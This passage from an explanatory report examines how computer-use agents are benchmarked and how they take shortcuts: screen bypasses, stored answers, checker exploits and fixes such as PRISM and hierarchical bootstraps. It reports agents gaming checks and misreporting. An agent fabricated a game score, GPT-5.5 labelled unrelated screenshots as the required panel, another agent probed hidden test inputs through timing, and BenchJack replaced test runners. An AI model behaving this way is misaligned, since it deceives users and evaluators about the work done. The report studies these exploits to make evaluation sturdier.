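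Code can also be more accurate. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that a screenshot leaves out information. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 might contain a typed number or a formula, and the rows that matter might be hidden. A person can find out by clicking around, but a script can read the cell's exact contents in one step.

Yang and colleagues at Salesforce built StateAct on this principle. Its main agent works through commands, Python and a file editor, and can't control the screen. When it finds no other route, it hands that part of the task to a second agent that controls the screen. This happened on 28 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A third agent handles websites, mostly by reading and changing the page's underlying structure. Before the run ends, a separate checker inspects the saved files without seeing the main agent's account of its work.

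All the versions in the table used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Version | Success rate | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent, using screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct with screen control given to the main agent | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Commands only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the reference agent, or about $29 per completed task compared with $351. It did so despite making more model calls, an average of 155 per task compared with 103. It used 55% fewer output tokens, but its total cost was about 89% lower, so most of the saving probably came from input. Text often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, and each helper agent starts with a fresh history instead of rereading the whole run.

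The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving. The gain is only about seven tasks, and the benchmark's designers ran the reference agent at the highest reasoning setting, which may also have made that run more expensive. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, going around the screen hardly changed accuracy: StateAct completed 78.4% and the reference agent 77.3%.

These results also don't show that an agent can do without the screen. The version limited to commands scored below the reference agent, but it also lacked the helper agents and the final check, so the missing screen may explain only part of the difference. Yang and colleagues say code doesn't help when a task is about appearance, such as the layout of a page, or when the only way forward is to drag an object or dismiss a window that no script can reach.

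*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between program interfaces, which let an agent specify exactly what should be done, and the screen, which lets it use old or proprietary software without such an interface. It recommends using program interfaces where they are adequate and authorized, and the screen otherwise. StateAct roughly follows this rule.

### The case against

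The opposing argument is that bypasses undermine the protocol validity of *OSWORLD 2.0*, which calls operation through the graphical interface "the central object of evaluation". An agent that avoids the interface may be useful, but a buyer can't tell from its score how it will handle an application that can only be used through one.

Steelman Labs makes this argument in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), using examples from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the site's internal address for reservations and sent the booking there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket the same way. Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing a model to control graphical interfaces.

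In the hotel task, the benchmark's designers included a pop-up that keeps moving, so that an agent has to hit a close button that may have shifted since the last screenshot. Sending the booking directly to the server avoids the pop-up, so it gets the user a room without showing that the agent can cope with a moving screen.

In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game and instead tried to set the recorded score to 150. That isn't good engineering on either view, because an altered score only makes it look as if the agent had played. In the ticket example, the user still gets what they asked for, though by an unusual route.

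Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the visible interface on most tasks. The benchmark's designers found a lower rate, about 33% of tasks, when they reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, program interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen, at 37% each.

StateAct is further evidence that an agent can score well despite weak screen skills. Yang and colleagues replaced StateAct's screen-control agent with a small model that earned only 66.9% partial credit on OSWorld-Verified by itself, compared with 80.9% for Opus 4.8. StateAct's score barely changed, from 81.9% to 81.1%. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the same replacement lowered partial credit from 61.6% to 43.2%, so that benchmark reveals the weakness better.

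In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do with only one route, using 440 desktop tasks with the same goals, starting states and checkers for both routes. One group of agents could use only the screen. The other could change the result only through ready-made commands for each application, and couldn't edit files directly or write its own code to get around the commands.

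| Model | Screen only | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

The commands were the main obstacle, since they could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. When Zhou and colleagues added missing commands, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the checkers to decide what to add, so this figure is an estimate of what a complete set of commands would allow, not what a user could expect today. The experiment supports the worry about software with no convenient program interface, but it doesn't show whether code is the better route when an agent is allowed to write its own code, as StateAct does.

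The better route also depended on the application. GPT-5.4 passed 88.2% of web tasks through the screen, while GPT-5.5 passed 35.3% through commands. In a game-making program, GPT-5.5 passed every task through commands, while GPT-5.4 passed 84.2% through the screen.

According to Steelman Labs, agents go around the screen because they can't use it as well as people can. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and precise movements, on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do much worse. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) found little sign of such a handicap. They gave the same models either a graphical interface or a program interface for four tasks, including finding a way through a 3D scene and marking objects in a video. The scores were within four points of each other, and the models scored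 higher with the graphical interface on two of the tasks.

Aggarwal and Welleck built the software themselves, and it waited for each action to finish before the next one began. Their result suggests that current models can use a clear interface that waits for them about as well as they can use a program interface. WebGames and the moving pop-up are harder tests, so the two findings are compatible.

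Steelman Labs also argues that working out a website's hidden interface takes more effort than the click it replaces. That may be true of the hotel booking, though Steelman Labs gives no costs for those runs. But StateAct's results show that bypassing the screen can save a great deal when the agent works with ordinary files.

### When the result isn't quite the same

Bypassing the screen doesn't serve the user if it damages the result, so those cases aren't in dispute. In an OSWorld 2.0 purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In a presentation task, it replaced an animated transition with a series of finished images. The images might look right on screen, but the user couldn't edit them as a transition.

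A direct request to a website could also skip steps that exist for a reason, such as a page showing the cancellation terms. *OSWORLD 2.0* treats bypasses as a safety concern partly because they can expose private information or disrupt other work. *ClawGUI* (2026), which presents a system for controlling phones, adds that users can watch an agent work on the screen and step in, but can't do this when it uses commands.

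These are reasons to check the result and limit what the agent may access, not to reject every script. A documented program interface is very different from a private address the agent found in a website's code. A useful test is whether the user would still accept the result after learning how the agent got it. Most people would accept a script that filled in their spreadsheet but not an invented game score.

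### Benchmarks that allow both routes

Some benchmarks avoid the dispute by permitting both routes. MCPWorld and OSWorld-MCP let agents combine clicks with calls to program interfaces. Li and colleagues object that most tasks in these benchmarks need only one of the two, so an agent that is good at just one may still score well. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, gives agents a broad set of tools and lists graphical software as the main tool for only 34% of its public tasks. Its score is more useful to a buyer who wants work done by any means than to one who needs an agent to control a screen.

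WeaveBench's 114 tasks are designed to require both the screen and commands. In one task, the agent has to notice a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edit the web server's settings file and then check the repair on the dashboard. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of the tasks. In a separate test, no model passed more than 1.8% using only the screen or more than 3.5% using only commands.

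Those low figures don't entirely prove that the tasks need both. In the screen-only runs, screenshots filled the model's context before the task ended, so a harness that dropped old screenshots might have done better. Some tasks also require screenshots as part of the finished work, which puts a command-only agent at a disadvantage.

WeaveBench gives no credit when its judging model finds that an agent bypassed a required interface. One task required the agent to reorder a document's sections in LibreOffice's Navigator panel and supply screenshots of the panel in use. GPT-5.5 edited the document's code instead, then took screenshots of unrelated dialog boxes and labelled them as the panel. The faked screenshots would justify a zero on their own. Penalizing the bypass is also fair here because the instructions specified the panel, but it would be harder to defend if the user had only asked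 to reorder the sections.

Training methods are also starting to combine the two routes. *CUA-Universe* (2026) asserts that skill with one doesn't transfer to the other, and it trains agents on tasks that mix them. *HybridCUA* (2026) rewards the agent both for finishing the task and for choosing a suitable interface. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records its commands in the terminal's history, so that a checker that reads the history will count them. Without that record, a correct solution might fail the check just because the agent hadn't typed the command in a visible window.

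As agents that use both clicks and commands enter older benchmarks, the rankings start to compare agents with different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used both on OSWorld 2.0 and acknowledges that the main official results typically come from agents limited to the graphical interface. The OSWorld-Verified table that Yutori copies handles this better, because it has a column showing whether an agent could take coding actions and lists the models that couldn't in a separate group.

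Even that label doesn't guarantee that an agent used the applications as intended, because an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and another data package this way, although its harness had no tool for running code. The label covers only the tools that the developer supplied, so finding out how the agent did the work requires reading its trajectory.

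### How shortcuts distort a cost comparison

The dispute over screen bypasses is about what a score means, but stored answers cause a simpler problem that gets worse when evaluators report cost. The argument below rests on the definitions of accuracy and cost, not on experiments.

Suppose an honest agent completes 70% of a benchmark's tasks at $0.70 per task. Another agent finds stored answers and passes 90% at $0.05 per task, because it does little work. On accuracy alone, the second agent leads by 20 points, but a reader who expected it to be more expensive might still choose the first. Once the evaluator adds cost, the second agent is better on both measures, and the honest one drops off the Pareto frontier. The second agent's cost per completed task appears to be about 6 cents, compared with $1 for the honest agent.

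Suppose that, without the stored answers, the second agent would complete 40% of the tasks at $0.60. For the same money, a buyer could give 86% of the tasks to the honest agent, leave the rest undone, and get 60% of the full set completed. The true frontier would therefore include the honest agent and exclude the second, the reverse of the published chart.

One false entry also does more harm to a frontier than to an ordinary ranking. In an accuracy ranking, it moves every honest agent below it down one place, but on the cost chart, it removes from the frontier every honest agent that costs more than 5 cents and scores less than 90%. A reader who looks only at the frontier may never consider those agents.

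A shortcut can distort cost even when it doesn't raise the score. On the programming task where Claude Opus 4.7 copied a fix that Luo and colleagues found it hadn't needed, the inflation gap was zero. But if copying the fix took fewer tokens than solving the task, that run made the model look cheaper than it was. This distortion is most extreme in blind replay.

StateAct's low cost is different because a user would actually pay about $7.80 for that kind of work. If a buyer can also leave some tasks undone, StateAct beats every agent in the June results for OSWorld 2.0. MiniMax M3 cost only $2.40 per task and completed 4.6% of the tasks, but spending the same average amount on StateAct would complete about 8.3%. This comparison is useful to a company that works in ordinary files and websites, but it could lead a company whose software can be reached only through the screen to choose the wrong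 agent.

### Low cost as a warning sign

The same connection can help evaluators. If shortcuts often make a run unusually cheap or fast, they can inspect those runs first.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that try to make numerical programs run faster. It flags programs that seem to run faster than the hardware allows, exceed a limit on plausible speedups, or contain suspicious code, such as code that reads a timer. People then inspect the flagged programs, which made up 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or about 0.5%.

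When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately relaxed their rules and reused the same inputs, an agent's program appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the original because it had stored its earlier result and was returning it. On new inputs, it was still 20 times as fast as the original. The agent had taken a shortcut, but it had also written a much better program. Rejecting all of its work would have been as wrong as accepting the first figure.

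A large speedup can also be genuine. On another problem, the model Kimi-K2.7 made a program 34.6 times as fast by splitting a calculation into independent parts and running them at the same time. Someone who assumed that any speedup above 20 times was cheating would have rejected this result.

Token counts can sometimes provide a limit for computer-use tasks, which have no equivalent of the hardware's maximum speed. Suppose an agent has to compare every entry in a report that takes 30,000 tokens to read. If it gives the right answer after receiving only 5,000 tokens of input, it can't have read the whole report itself. It may have found a stored answer, or run a script that read the report and returned only the result. An evaluator who notices the low count can check the trajectory to see which happened.

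A low price is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a low token count, because prices differ so much between models. In cua-speedrun, GPT-5.6 Luna at its high setting cost about 3 cents per OSWorld task, less than the hypothetical cheat's 5 cents. Caching, sending several actions at once and using a suitable script can all lower the cost without cheating. Li and colleagues' agent without a screen needed half as many model calls as the one with a screen, so an alarm set at half the usual number of calls would constantly flag a legitimate method.

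Evaluators can reduce false alarms by comparing runs of the same task, ideally by the same agent. Even then, most flagged runs may contain no shortcut. If 20 of 1,000 passing runs contain a shortcut and 15 of those are among the cheapest 50, an evaluator who flags and inspects those 50 will find 35 runs without a shortcut and miss five runs with one. That is still far more efficient than reading all 1,000, but lowering a score because of the flag alone would be unfair.

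Some shortcuts are slow or expensive, like the hundreds of submissions on EdgeBench. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, an agent slowed its own program on purpose. The agent could see only the program's reported speed, so it made the program pause for a time that depended on the hidden inputs and tried to work out their values from that speed. An evaluator who inspected only unusually fast runs would have missed the attempt.

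## How can a benchmark be made to resist shortcuts?

Inspecting suspicious runs afterwards will miss some shortcuts, so benchmark designers also try to prevent them. Each remedy fixes a particular weakness but leaves others.

| Weakness | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can alter the checker or its results | Run the checker on a separate machine | The agent can fabricate the files that the checker collects |
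| The agent can find the reference answers | Keep them off the agent's machine and the public web | The agent may guess, or remember answers from training |
| The checker accepts text that only looks right | Check the application's internal records | An agent with enough access can edit those records |
| Recorded actions work again | Change the starting state on each attempt | The agent may still know in advance how to do the task |
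| The agent guesses, or avoids a required interface | Keep the full trajectory and audit it | Some shortcuts look like ordinary work |

Designers can find some of these weaknesses easily. Wang and colleagues, who built the attack program BenchJack, turned their eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. One item is to run an agent that returns nothing. Any task that gives this agent credit has a faulty checker. This test would have caught the WildClawBench task that gave full marks to an empty summary.

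The remedies can also conflict. Auditors need trajectories, and automated searches such as HackDetect can't work without them. *OSWORLD 2.0* released its agents' trajectories along with the tasks. But if a task always starts the same way, a script could replay a published successful trajectory, or a model could learn from it. Designers could avoid this by showing trajectories only to auditors until the tasks are retired.

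### Held-out tasks

Developers can't write rules for tasks they have never seen, so a benchmark should keep some tasks secret. Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed 17 agent benchmarks in 2024, argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the broader the ability a benchmark claims to measure, the more its secret tasks should differ from the public ones. They distinguish four levels of generality.

| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
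|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | US school math problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Booking a flight | The same job under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Using the web | Entire tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Web browsing and robotics | Entire domains | 0 of 2 |

The counts include benchmarks whose designers only planned a held-out set. Seven of the 17 had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level the designers intended, so the division between levels is uncertain.

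The shortcuts a held-out set can reveal depend on how its tasks differ from the public ones. A secret version of WebArena with a different URL format would expose STeP's built-in rule for user profile addresses. A test of general web use would also need secret tasks on websites that developers haven't seen.

Secrecy doesn't prevent every shortcut, because an agent that can alter the checker can do so on a secret task too. Secrecy also weakens as a benchmark is used, since developers learn something from every score they get back, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

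### PRISM and DigiWorld

After showing that a blind script could match a leading model on OSWorld, D'Oro and colleagues proposed five principles for designing benchmarks, which they call PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the checker reads the application's internal records wherever possible, instead of judging from screenshots.
- **Realistic environments:** the applications look and behave like real ones.
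- **Integrity-checked configurations:** software confirms that each version of a task is possible, fits the data in the application and isn't already complete.
- **Sandboxed execution:** the benchmark needs no outside services and can return to an exact starting state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features change independently, such as the data, the appearance and the opening screen.

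D'Oro and colleagues applied these principles in DigiWorld, a set of 15 Android apps they built for shopping, banking, travel and other everyday uses. It has 387 task templates, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>", and filling in the blanks produces more than 4,300 specific tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten opening states. Multiplying these numbers gives roughly 4.3 million combinations, and they count more than 3.2 million verified ones.

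For a payment task, the software first excludes accounts with too little money. It also runs the checker before the agent acts and discards any version of the task that already passes. At the start of a run, it loads the chosen data, theme and opening state. The agent can tap, type and scroll but has no programming tools, so it can't edit the app's database directly. When the agent stops, the checker compares the database with its original contents.

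The replay script had a 6.9% success rate on DigiWorld, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. It succeeded mainly on simple navigation tasks, such as opening the contact list or logging out, where the right button was always in the same place. It failed almost all tasks that involved searching or filtering data.

This shows that the variation defeats blind replay, the crudest form of memorization. A model trained on the 15 apps could still learn where their menus lead and how to complete each template, then apply that knowledge to new names and amounts. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, DigiWorld changes the conditions of known jobs. To test whether an agent can use unfamiliar apps, DigiWorld's designers would also have to hold out some apps.

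D'Oro and colleagues rated ten other benchmarks and found that none fully met all five principles. OSWorld fully met the principles of privileged verification, realism and sandboxing, partly met integrity, and failed on variability. WebVoyager met only realism, because it uses live websites and a judging model.

Some of these ratings seem generous. OSWorld gets full marks for privileged verification, although an agent could fabricate many of the results it checks. Reading internal records helps only if the agent can't write arbitrary content into them. OSWorld also gets full marks for sandboxing, although it has tasks on live websites.

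### BenchJack's repair loop

Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to improve benchmarks. After it finds an exploit, a second coding agent patches the flaws, and BenchJack attacks the repaired version. This continues until BenchJack finds no working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

The first round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The table shows the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit before and after that round on seven of the ten benchmarks.

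| Benchmark | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on OSWorld, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench, the four benchmarks that had improved most. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

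The first patches to WebArena moved the reference answers to separate files, stopped the browser from opening local files, and limited the length of answers. BenchJack still passed 52 of the 812 tasks by submitting one answer that contained every whole number from 0 to 999, along with "yes", "no" and a few other common replies. This worked because the checker only looked for the right word somewhere in the text.

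The OSWorld patches stopped the grading computer from running text from the virtual machine as code. They also required at least three other actions before an agent could get credit for declaring a task impossible. BenchJack still passed 29 of the impossible tasks by waiting a few times and then declaring them impossible.

Another OSWorld patch gives zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the virtual machine, where the agent could change it. This closes the shortcut, but an honest agent would also get zero. The patched benchmark also gives no credit to an agent that correctly sees from the first screenshot that a task is impossible. Lower exploitability is therefore not enough to show that a repair is good. Designers should also rerun honest agents to check that correct work still passes.

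The patches generally worked only on benchmarks that already kept the agent well separated from the evidence used for grading. On Terminal-Bench, the tests run in a container (an isolated software environment) that the agent fully controls. The patches put secret markers around the test results to prevent the agent from inserting false results. BenchJack got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests, so its false results appeared between the genuine markers. Wang and colleagues recommend running the tests in a fresh, separate container.

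Even a result of zero does not show whether a benchmark resists blind replay. A replay script actually completes the tasks, so a perfect checker should pass it. Repairing OSWorld's checkers will not remove this weakness unless its designers also vary the starting states.

### Scoring the steps along the way

In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia tried scoring how an agent works as well as what it produces. They divided 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and inserting a chart. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling each step of sample runs with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

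A judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, does the same for new runs. It receives the whole trajectory at once, including hundreds of screenshots. Its verdicts on whether subgoals were completed matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, compared with a success rate of 83.4% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the 7.7-point difference doesn't measure score inflation. OSWorld-Pro tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. Researchers would have to apply both scoring methods to the same runs to find out whether scoring the steps lowers the result.

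Scoring the steps could reveal some shortcuts. For example, if an agent downloads a finished presentation, the trajectory would show no work on the individual slides. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the judge on runs with known shortcuts. The judge was much weaker at deciding whether a step made progress than at deciding whether a subgoal was complete. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels, it scored 74.7 for progress, while a second person scored 94.1. The judge might therefore accept a finished file even though the agent skipped the work. It also reads the agent's own reasoning, which could mislead it.

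The method could penalize valid work too. One task, which requires a spreadsheet, a written report and a presentation, is divided into 13 ordered subgoals. A person might reasonably make the title slide before finishing the report, but the judge's instructions allow each step to count only toward the current subgoal or the next one. They also describe steps that serve several subgoals as rare, although a single script could create an entire spreadsheet. Each subgoal also specifies an application, which could count against an agent that got the same result another way.

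*OSWORLD 2.0* avoided this problem by checking the final state against all checkpoints in any order, which seems fairer than a fixed order for a benchmark meant to allow different routes. Designers could still use a step-by-step judge to choose runs for human review. The checker was tested both for giving credit for work the agent hadn't done and for rejecting correct work. Two people completed each task independently, and several strong agents attempted it to reveal solutions that the task's author hadn't expected.

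Step-by-step scoring is more clearly useful for finding wasted effort. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row without progress. A final-state check would give that run the same score as a direct solution.

### Confidence intervals for varied tasks

Six models scored between 74.4% and 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro, with one run per task. The margin of error on each score is about five points, so these results don't establish an order among the six.

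Varying the tasks makes uncertainty harder to calculate. An agent may fail because it made an unlucky choice or because it got a harder version of the task. Rerunning the same version measures only the variation from the agent's choices. Tasks in one app also share menus and layouts, so an agent that struggles with one task may struggle with many others in that app.

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is especially poor for small numbers of runs. If *p* is the observed success rate in *R* runs, it is

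*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*R*).

If an agent passes all three of its runs, *p* is 1 and the interval has no width, as if three successes proved that the agent would never fail. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With *z* = 1.96, its center is

(*p* + *z*²/2*R*)/(1 + *z*²/*R*),

and it extends in each direction by

(*z*/(1 + *z*²/*R*)) √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*R* + *z*²/4*R*²).

For three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100%. The formula is also useful for a whole benchmark with one run per task. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate of 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 has an interval of about 14% to 29%, which includes Opus 4.7's 18.2%.

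D'Oro and colleagues tested both intervals in simulations based on DigiWorld results. With three runs of one task version, the ordinary (Wald) 95% interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time. The gap was large because agents usually passed every run of a given version or failed every run, and in both cases the Wald interval has zero width.

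For a score that combines many apps, tasks and versions, they use a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. The hierarchical version works as follows:

1. Within each app, draw task templates at random until there are as many as before. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each chosen template, draw again from the data sets, themes and other conditions tested.
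3. For each chosen version of the task, draw again from its runs.
4. Calculate the average success rate for each app, then average the apps equally.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

In the main simulation, confidence intervals computed by resampling only the runs missed the true score 83% of the time. Also resampling the conditions reduced this to 44%, and adding the templates reduced it to the intended 5%. These rates depend on how much the tasks vary. In another simulation, intervals from resampling only the runs missed 40% of the time, while those from resampling all three never missed but were five times as wide.

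The method keeps the apps fixed, so its interval describes performance on DigiWorld's 15 apps, not on apps in general. Even so, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped widely, and D'Oro and colleagues don't consider the difference in performance meaningful.

### How reliable are repeated OSWorld runs?

An average score also doesn't tell a user whether an agent will succeed again on the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured this with pass^*k*, the probability that *k* attempts all succeed. If an agent passed *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

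C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that passed eight of ten runs would have a pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%. The researchers ran each OSWorld task three times, then repeated the test with clearer instructions.

| Model | Average success, original | All three succeed, original | Average success, clarified | All three succeed, clarified |
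|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of tasks. If it had the same 70.2% chance on every task, that figure would have been about 35%. The actual figure was higher because the model consistently passed some tasks and failed others. Three runs of 361 tasks therefore provide less information than 1,083 independent tests. Treating all 1,083 results as independent gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, while treating each task as one unit gives about 4.

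The researchers compared two conditions using McNemar's test, which looks at the tasks whose result changed. With clearer instructions, the number of tasks GPT-5 passed every time rose by 48. The number rose by 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and by 9 for Kimi K2.5, though Kimi's gain was too small to rule out chance. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from vague instructions rather than the agents. But the researchers used the checking scripts to write the clarifications, so the new instructions may also have revealed what the scripts checked for.

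### The price of a more resistant benchmark

D'Oro and colleagues report that a DigiWorld evaluation takes 7,740 runs per model, 20 for each of 387 templates. Many machines working at once can finish these in a few hours. The model calls would cost about $4,100 at $0.53 per run, which is what GPT-6 Astra costs on OSWorld at its low setting. Long tasks are far more expensive. Running every OSWorld 2.0 task 20 times with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $156,000 at the benchmark's June prices.

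An evaluator with a limited budget usually learns more about average performance from new versions of a task than from repeats of one version. Suppose there are *n* versions with *R* runs each. Let *B* be the variance in success rates between versions and *W* the average variance between runs of the same version. The variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nR*).

If *B* = 0.18 and *W* = 0.03, one run on each of 60 versions gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Twenty runs on each of three versions cost the same but give a standard error of about 25 points. Repeats are still needed to measure reliability, so it is sensible to run most versions once and repeat a small random sample.

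Evaluators can also save money by using fewer tasks, but developers can more easily tune their agents to a small fixed set. Evaluators could reduce that risk by drawing a new set for each evaluation.

Auditing adds to the cost of evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 82 cents per task as the judge for *OSWorld-Pro*, more than the 51 cents that GPT-5.6 Luna costs as an agent. Luna can do the judging for about 5 cents, but its verdicts on completed subgoals matched the human labels 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for Sol. Evaluators could use the cheaper judge on every run and pay for a better one, or a person, only in doubtful cases.

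Designers of web tasks have to choose between realism and reproducibility. The copied web services in *OSWORLD 2.0* make tests repeatable but leave out the unplanned changes that real users face. Kapoor and colleagues suggest collecting real changes to websites and secretly adding them to the test. They also suggest trying leading agents on the real equivalents of benchmark tasks. Evaluators should report live results separately, with the test dates and the number of tasks that websites blocked, so that readers don't mistake a site failure for a weaker agent.

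### An example report

The report below is for an invented agent on an invented desktop benchmark. The benchmark has 300 secret tasks in ten applications, and the agent attempted each task from three starting states, making 900 runs.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.0% (558 of 900 runs); 95% interval 57% to 67%, from a hierarchical bootstrap |
| Reliability | Passed from all three starting states on 48% of tasks |
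| Cost | $0.80 per run, including failures; $1.29 per completed task; model calls only, at prices on the test date |
| Time | 140 seconds per run on average, from instruction to final action |
| Permitted tools | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard; no separate code tool; internet limited to the benchmark's own sites |
| Harness | Name and version, exact model, reasoning setting, 100-step limit, up to five actions per call, full history cached |
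| Audit coverage | A model searched all 558 passes and flagged 24; people read those and 100 random unflagged passes, confirming 18 shortcuts among the flagged runs and none among the others |
| Inflation gap | 9.2 points on the 40 tasks with a known shortcut, from 75.0% with it open to 65.8% with it closed; 95% interval −2 to 21 |
| Effect on the whole score | 1.2 points, which would lower the success rate to 60.8% |

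To measure the inflation gap, the evaluators reran all 40 affected tasks from the same starting states, not just the 18 successful runs in which the agent had taken the shortcut. Rerunning only those successes would have made the gap look too large, because some would have failed by chance. The interval for the gap includes zero, so the shortcut may not have raised the score. The audit found no shortcuts in 100 unflagged passes, but the true rate could still be up to about 4%.
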